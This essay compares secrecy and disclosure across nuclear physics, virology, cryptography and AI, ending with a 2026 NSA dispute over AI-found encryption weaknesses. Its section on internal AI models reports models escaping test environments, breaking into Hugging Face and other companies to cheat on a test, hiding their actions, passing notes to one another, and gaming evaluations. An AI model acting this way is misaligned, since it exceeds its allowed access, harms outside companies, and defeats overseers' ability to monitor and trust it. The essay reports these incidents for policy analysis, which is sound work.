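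Both readings are reasonable. The delay makes sense as a security measure for one model, but it does very little to slow the field unless other companies respond to it.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a bolder version in which one company stops frontier training, moves its researchers to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. This plan limits how much the company loses by going first. Irving concedes that conditional promises are awkward for companies, which would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why.

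Columbia's physicists tried something similar in 1939. They held back their papers for a few weeks to see whether the French would do the same, and published when the French refused.

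## When the research endangers the people doing it

Szilard and Breit wanted to keep fission results from people who might use them to build a bomb. But some research can cause a disaster even when everybody involved means well, and hiding the results does nothing to prevent it. Secrecy can make an accident more likely, because people need to know what they are handling to handle it safely.

### Accidents in the bomb project

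On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, accidentally started a chain reaction while working by hand with plutonium. He died of radiation poisoning. Louis Slotin died the same way nine months later. During Slotin's accident, a colleague saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin stopped the reaction by pulling the equipment apart almost at once, but he had received the highest dose of anyone in the room. Los Alamos then ended all hands-on experiments of this kind and required operators to use remote-controlled machines (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2014).

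Slotin was an expert who had advised on similar experiments at Oak Ridge, so more information would probably not have saved him. The workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did need more information. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army wanted to keep all knowledge of the bomb at Los Alamos. His colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting Oak Ridge anyway, because the plant kept getting its measurements wrong. There he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

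The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed that any smaller amount was harmless. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more effective, so a far smaller amount dissolved in water can give off lethal radiation. Los Alamos sent Feynman to inspect the plant, where he found many boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed. The staff then learned to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

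Feynman told this story about thirty years later, and he is its hero, but secrecy affected safety elsewhere too. W. K. MacCready, who worked at the Hanford plutonium plant, says in a Nuclear Museum interview that managers could not tell operators which chemicals they were using.

Edward Teller had raised a much larger danger in 1942, that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They found that at every temperature the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, by a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case. They still recommended more work, because the argument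 was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

Only people inside the project could check this calculation before the test. They got it right. In 1954, however, American weapons scientists overlooked an important reaction in a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Secrecy had kept outside reviewers from looking for the error, though they might have missed it too.

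### Infections and escapes

A laboratory accident with a virus can harm far more people than a criticality accident, because the virus can spread. Most laboratory infections stop with the first patient, often because the microbe doesn't spread easily between people. The contested gain-of-function experiments weaken that protection by making a virus spread more easily between mammals. A worker might catch the altered virus, feel well enough to go home, and infect others before anyone noticed the infection.

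Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69 per cent of the infections. Half the cases involved a single type of salmonella, so the total is a poor guide to the risk from dangerous viruses. More than three quarters of the cases were in the United States, probably because reporting is better there rather than because laboratories are worse. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 cases from 2000 to 2024. Three more years can hardly explain the increase, so the count must depend heavily on how researchers search for cases.

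The American record is fairly reassuring. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. But in 2003 and 2004, SARS infected six people in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. The Taiwanese laboratory worked at the highest level of containment. One of the Chinese researchers passed the virus to her mother, who died.

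*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported leaks since 1901, 56 of which infected people in the community. The worst case of secrecy was in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter and didn't replace it, and the escaping spores killed at least 66 people. The plant's senior officers knew about the accident but didn't tell city officials. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Russia admitted the truth thirteen years later.

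The most disputed case is the influenza of 1977. A strain that had disappeared in 1957 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread worldwide, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. It was nearly identical to strains from about 1950. Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had almost certainly been kept frozen in the intervening years.

Dhawan and Pan-ngum's review treats the outbreak as an accidental laboratory release. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a vaccine trial is more likely, because the virus appeared in three places in China almost simultaneously. They also cite a Chinese virologist's private remark that researchers had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin*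 leaves both explanations open. Either way, scientists probably started a worldwide epidemic by mistake. But if a trial that deliberately infected people caused the outbreak, the outbreak is poor evidence of how often viruses escape from a sealed laboratory.

### How likely is an escape?

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, on terms set out in HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). The pause potentially affected 18 projects and gave officials time to weigh the risks against the benefits. Scientists then published estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of millions.

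Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used a record of four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years to estimate that each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year. They put the chance that one infection would spread worldwide at 5 to 60 per cent, so a given laboratory would have a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They assumed that the virus would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, or between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. (The article first gave lower totals, which they later corrected.) On these figures, each laboratory would cause an average of 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths a year.

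They acknowledged that the estimate could be too high, because most of this work is done in laboratories with extra protection and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the accident data were American and other countries may have weaker standards.

Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the H5N1 bird flu experiments, said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* describes the estimate Fouchier then made. He started from the same accident records but allowed for his laboratory's extra barriers, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine. He concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

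Part of the disagreement was about how to interpret a record with no infections. After n worker-years without an infection, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because even at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. Fouchier put the risk of infection below one in 10 million per worker-year. A record with no infections would be enough on its own to support this only after about 30 million worker-years. In 2010 the United States had 10,639 people approved to work with dangerous agents, and they would need about 2,800 years to accumulate that many.

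Fouchier's figure therefore depends on his precautions working as planned. His critics cited recent accidents at federal laboratories as evidence that procedures often fail. Fouchier considered those accidents irrelevant because they involved different viruses or less secure laboratories, or infected nobody. His estimate looks far too low, because people working in these laboratories sometimes skip steps. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, although it is too wide to settle whether a particular experiment is worth doing.

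A small risk at each laboratory also adds up across many laboratories and years. Rozell cites a calculation by Klotz and Sylvester that assumed a 0.3 per cent chance of an escape each year at each of 42 laboratories. The chance of at least one escape in 13 years is then 1 − 0.997⁵⁴⁶, or about 80 per cent, though most escapes would not cause a pandemic.

Rozell doubted that any calculation could end the argument, partly because nobody can predict the benefits of basic research. He recommended removing the hazard where possible, such as by using a weakened virus. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran the other H5N1 experiment, agreed that this would work for some research. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, and Lipsitch warned in an interview that the decision could lead to an accidental pandemic (Harvard Chan School, 2018).

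### AI models inside the company

AI developers also do research that can accidentally hurt outsiders. They train powerful models and use them internally before anyone outside has tested them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told a briefing in September that such models had not necessarily been through much safety testing and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

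Several incidents had already made this a practical worry. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test. They had also breached a second company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. In September OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

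OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off during the Hugging Face test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Testers can have a good reason to remove such protections, because finding out the worst a model can do requires letting it try. Virologists sometimes need live virus for a similar reason. But the test environment then has to contain the model. The employees at both companies who said that their internal models had become hard to contain therefore had some public evidence for that claim.

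The weapons-style model would have helped in part, because the isolated data centres that Aschenbrenner wanted as a defence against spies would also have kept these models away from other companies' computers. But secrecy about the accidents would have made it harder for other developers to learn from them. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack that officials in a classified programme might have withheld.

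### Where the comparison with pathogens fails

Virologists can measure how deadly a virus is in animals and how easily it spreads between them. The results may not apply perfectly to people, but a virus doesn't behave differently because somebody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability. Records of what a model did can also be misleading. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the models that attacked Hugging Face had tried to hide what they had done, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

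Containment also interferes more with the purpose of AI development. Researchers can keep a virus in a sealed room for years and still publish what they learn, but developers build models to be used. Much of a model's useful work involves running software, reading websites or changing files, any of which may give it a way out. Replacing the hazard with something weaker, as Rozell recommends, works for some AI experiments but defeats the purpose of building a frontier model.

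The comparison can also make AI look worse than it is. Nobody can switch off a virus, but a company can shut down its own copies of a model, and a copy that got out would need suitable chips to run on. The 2026 incidents were break-ins, and Gioino reports no injuries from them.

Some experts consider the larger AI hazard speculative. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that companies can control AI largely through ordinary engineering, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. They regarded catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discussed. On this view, the incidents were security failures with familiar remedies, much like the procedural errors behind most laboratory infections. This is a reasonable reading of a test with the safeguards off, but OpenAI's agents had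 also been passing notes to one another for months before the attack, which is less reassuring.

The sceptics are right that nobody has shown, with anything like the rigour of the calculation about the atmosphere, how such incidents would lead to a catastrophe. Teller and his colleagues could compare the energy that hot air would gain and lose. There is no similar calculation for what a more capable model will do, so nobody can rule out a disaster that way either. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

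### Biosafety levels and safety frameworks

Biologists match a laboratory's safety level to the danger of the microbe. Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for deadly ones that often have no treatment or vaccine. Each level requires certain equipment, building features and working practices. Merler and colleagues cite a count of 38 level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. The United States alone had 1,362 at level 3 in 2008.

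AI developers use a similar idea in their safety frameworks. They name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and state what protections they will add if a model has them. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, even called its tiers AI Safety Levels. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

The biological system is stricter. A laboratory normally chooses its biosafety level before work begins, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training. Biosafety level 3 means much the same thing in different American laboratories, but each AI company sets its own thresholds and can change them. American inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents, while most of the AI commitments are voluntary.

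The published safety tests mostly concern a model's release, but the 2026 break-ins happened during internal testing. Developers who followed biosafety more closely would assume before training that a new model will be more dangerous than the last, and would protect it accordingly from the start. Their staff would still make mistakes, as staff did in the level 4 laboratory in Taiwan.

Biology is a poor model for reporting those mistakes. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack on its systems. But if a model escapes from a test without reaching anyone else's computers, the public may have to rely on the developer to disclose it.

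## How much defenders need the dangerous knowledge

Hiding a dangerous discovery does much more harm if the people who would defend against it need to know how it works. A company can't repair a flaw in its software without knowing where the flaw is, but someone building a fallout shelter has no use for a warhead design.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They deal only with security, but they accept that publication's other benefits, such as advancing science and letting outsiders monitor laboratories, could justify publishing something that helps attackers more than defenders.

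### Attackers, defenders and delays

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out of the decision to publish, because every laboratory can make it. They want researchers to ask instead what the whole field should decide. This is good advice for a journal or a funding agency, but a laboratory that withholds a result protects hardly anyone if its rivals publish it a month later.

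Attackers also have to notice a finding, understand it and have the other resources needed to use it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This zone differs for each part of an AI release. The idea in a paper helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, the code helps weaker programmers, and the weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

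Defenders may also already know the information or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing flaws was normal in computer security.

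Suppose attackers would need A months to get an unpublished finding, and defenders need D months to protect everyone once they know about it. If the discoverer publishes at once, people are exposed for D months. If the discoverer tells only the defenders, people are exposed for D − A months, or not at all if A is larger than D. If the discoverer tells nobody, the defenders start work only after the first attack, and people are exposed for at least D months.

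A private warning shortens exposure by A months, the defenders' head start, up to a maximum of D, the time they need to make the repair. A flaw that takes one month to repair and a year to rediscover can be repaired before attackers find it. But A shrinks as more people hear the warning, because any of them may leak it. This calculation also assumes that the defenders can find a solution without the public's help.

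### Bombs, viruses and software

For a nuclear weapon, D is effectively infinite. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. It would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Civil defence planners need to know how large the explosion is and what the fallout does, but the American government has published books on those subjects since 1950 without revealing warhead designs. A country may deter an attack by building its own bomb, but this kind of defence spreads the weapon.

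Biological findings are more useful to defenders, but defenders need time to use them. Besides guiding flu monitoring, the findings can give vaccine makers a genome to work from. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and that December a British patient received the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial. Eleven months was extraordinarily fast, but more than 1.5 million people had died by then. Hiding the genome would not have prevented those deaths, because the virus was already spreading. If a dangerous trait existed only in a laboratory, however, publishing it would give attackers those eleven months as a head start. For some viruses, such as HIV, decades of work have not produced a vaccine.

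Publication has worked best for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws are also common enough that attackers may well find a given one themselves. The discoverer usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. Without a deadline, a company could ignore the report.

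A patch protects only people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been using for spying. A month later, unknown hackers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited the flaw, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other victims. Computers with the March patch were safe. The NSA, which also helps protect American communications, had kept the flaw secret for years so it could spy on foreign ones, and this left everyone else exposed to anyone who found or stole the same knowledge.

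AI strains this system because a model can find flaws faster than people repair them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, almost all the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. In a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), technology leaders said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, but they also expected more numerous and more complicated attacks. If D grows because repair teams can't keep up, a fixed 90-day deadline becomes harder to justify.

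### What AI researchers borrowed from software

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such models to guard against misuse. One of the graduates who rebuilt GPT-2 complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, while software researchers often wait only about one month.

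Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too freely from other fields. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch the way they patch software. In 2019, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and it would be very hard to make them stop. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms.

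Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover that wrote fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect it. When the researchers removed the articles their own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on such articles.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant share of AI cases. They wrote before modern chatbots existed, and mainly about deliberate misuse. An appendix extends their analysis to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers, but it barely covers the case in which the model itself is the danger.

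In AI research, the defenders are safety researchers, and what they need depends on what they want to find out. Someone testing whether a model deceives its supervisors has to use the model, perhaps with its safeguards off. Someone studying how the deception works inside the network needs the weights. A researcher who wants to learn which part of the training caused it also needs the training methods, which are among the insights companies most want to hide. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, but they are months behind the leading models and may not show the behaviour being studied.

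Safety researchers need access to frontier models more often than they need published details of how to build them. Companies can provide much of this access on their own premises. They can do something similar for people who defend computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model's strongest cyber capabilities would at first go only to trusted testers. This arrangement works less well for research into training methods, because a researcher who finds the cause of a problem may be unable to explain it to colleagues elsewhere.

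### The NSA and the professors

Cryptography is a hard case because people trust a code only after experts have tried to break it. Attackers and defenders therefore do much the same research.

Until the 1970s, governments did most of it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it. (Mathematicians working for the British government had already found both ideas but couldn't publish them.)

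In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society whose members were about to discuss cryptography at a conference. He warned that publishing cryptography research could violate US arms export rules, which covered encryption equipment and technical data about it. He wrote from his home address as an ordinary member, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

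The letter worked for a few months. MIT stopped posting copies of the Rivest group's paper, which thousands of people had requested after reading about it in *Scientific American*. Stanford's lawyers worried about defending graduate students in court, so Hellman presented two students' papers for them. But the government prosecuted nobody, and in December MIT sent out the copies.

The agency had more legal power over patents. In April 1978, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions at the agency's request. One was by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was a voice scrambler designed by a group in Seattle. Under a 1951 law, the inventors could go to prison for two years for describing their own devices. Davida's university protested, the press took an interest, and the government lifted his order in June and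 the Seattle group's in October.

Meanwhile, lawyers at the Justice Department had privately concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, considered asking for powers like those the government had over Restricted Data, but he also opened talks with the universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

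Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and the agency seldom objected. The arrangement did little to restrain anyone else. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, and Xerox held it back. An outside reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. By the late 1990s, public-key cryptography was protecting online shopping, and the government was giving up most of its export controls on encryption.

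The NSA's failure to restrict cryptography papers looks like a clear defeat for secrecy, and a fortunate one. The agency had a real interest at stake, since strong encryption makes eavesdropping harder, but the papers mostly explained how to protect messages. Publication gave defenders a complete solution that they could distribute as software, so Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favour publication here about as strongly as they can.

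The papers that now worry the agency are about breaking codes, and those have a less familiar precedent. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attack while designing what became the American government's encryption standard, and they made the standard resistant to it. The NSA already knew the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. It stayed secret until Biham and Shamir published it in about 1990.

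Users of the standard were therefore safe without knowing why, and the NSA kept a useful tool for some 16 years. But designers who had never heard of the attack produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it, and many academics suspected that the NSA had secretly weakened the standard, because nobody would explain the design. The secret was easier to keep because very few people outside government were looking for such methods in the 1970s.

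### The warning of December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing this kind of result. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes improved attacks on two algorithms, but the attacks did not put any system in use at risk.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had by then privately told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

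On 2 December the NSA told the owners of systems that carry secret government information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. The agency disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use, and called these and quantum computing together "a significant threat", but gave no technical details. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

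Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, since a rival might use them to work out how far behind it is.

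But they didn't endorse a long halt. They cited an essay published that week by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The next day, a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who say the agency is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. It may also require companies to show it any significant finding first and to limit what ordinary customers can do with AI models in this field. The sources say all three companies have paused such research, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

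On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was protecting the companies from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, the NSA neither confirms nor denies Reuters's account of the proposed clearances, because it doesn't mention them.

### Theft, and time to upgrade

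The government's case rests partly on the risk of espionage. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, and that the companies are largely responsible for their own security. A pause would protect better than any security measure because a finding can't be stolen before it is made.

Upgrading is also slow. Some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, so owners may have to replace the whole device. The NSA points out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. No upgrade will protect the messages they have already copied. Those are protected only as long as adversaries don't know how to break the encryption, much as with a bomb design, although old messages usually matter less over time.

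Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted much of this reasoning. In a podcast quoted by Reuters, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

One of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI is only 90 days behind American AI. If that holds for cryptography and nobody steals anything, secrecy would give defenders about three more months to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI may need nearly seven months from December to finish their own upgrade, so secrecy would cut their exposure from about seven months to four. A bank that needs three years would be exposed for 33 months instead of 36, and could reduce that far more by upgrading faster.

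The 90-day figure is a rough estimate of the lead in general ability. China's shortage of chips could make the true delay in code-breaking much longer, and theft could make it close to zero, so guarding the existing findings makes more sense than it may seem from a 90-day lead. The case for continuing the pause is weaker, because the pause also keeps defenders from learning which other codes are unsafe. By early December it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of the sources, which is most of a 90-day lead.

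### Who needs to know what

Critics doubt that the plan can work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that Americans would be more exposed if fewer people looked for weaknesses. His example is the Clipper chip, a system the government proposed in 1993 that would have let officials read encrypted communications when authorised. Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key weakness, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

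Most defenders in 2026 don't need to know the weakness in their encryption, because the replacement standards already exist. A hospital only has to know what to replace and how soon, and its engineers can install the new encryption without understanding how the old encryption failed. This is unusual. People who monitor flu, for example, have to know the mutation itself.

The people who set deadlines and those who check the replacements do need details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, has named no affected algorithms, and that experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Organisations that can't judge the danger may rush their upgrades, which can take important systems down. By contrast, when Anthropic released a paper on 30 November on the mathematics behind the new standards,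 outside cryptographers soon judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. They can't reassure the public in the same way about findings they aren't allowed to discuss.

The warning also reveals something about the hidden discovery. Soghoian describes experts trying to work out what it is from the official advice on which algorithms to replace. Officials can hardly avoid this, since the advice has to say what to replace to be useful. The advice is therefore an attention hazard, although an attacker who guesses right still has to find the method.

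Giving the NSA a first look raises a different problem, because the agency also breaks codes. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that it had secretly tried to undermine encryption, including by influencing a NIST standard, which NIST later withdrew. If the NSA sees every weakness first, it could keep some secret for spying, as it did with the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses the companies found, which only people with access to classified information can answer. However, the NSA has just urged everyone to replace the affected codes, and did so sooner than the companies expected, which an agency trying to preserve its own access would be unlikely to do.

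### Three positions on one case

The companies' approach was closest to selective disclosure. They reported the weaknesses privately, the government warned potential victims, and neither of them published the method. This has gone better than the bird flu redactions because a protective measure was ready and most people could use it without the missing details. It would be harder to repeat for a dangerous capability that has no replacement ready.

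The proposed clearances and first look would be much closer to weapons-style secrecy. Such secrecy also suits code-breaking better than AI research in general, since a rule could cover only attacks on widely used encryption and leave most other work alone. But the three agencies attribute the new danger to models that are good at hard mathematics. A clearance rule could stop an American company from using such a model to attack encryption, but equally good models abroad would still have the ability. The rule could also shut out foreign cryptographers who work for American companies, and might forbid some of them to read their own results.

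Supporters of openness can fairly say that the NSA was wrong about the professors in the 1970s. But the comparison helps them less than they suggest, because those professors were publishing encryption methods, while the companies have found ways to break some defenses. Their better argument is that American secrecy can't bind foreign laboratories, but nobody can test this yet without knowing how close those laboratories are to the same discoveries.

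The legal position is just as uncertain. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research, and that the NSA's authority to impose restrictions is unclear. Geo News notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. If the government tries to stop academics from publishing, it may face the objection its own lawyers raised in 1978. A request to a few companies avoids that problem as long as they agree to it.

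It is also unclear from the reports when the pause would end. If it is meant to allow time for the upgrade, it could end once the most important systems are upgraded, which should be by the middle of 2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI. If officials want to wait for the last old device with built-in encryption, it could continue for many years.
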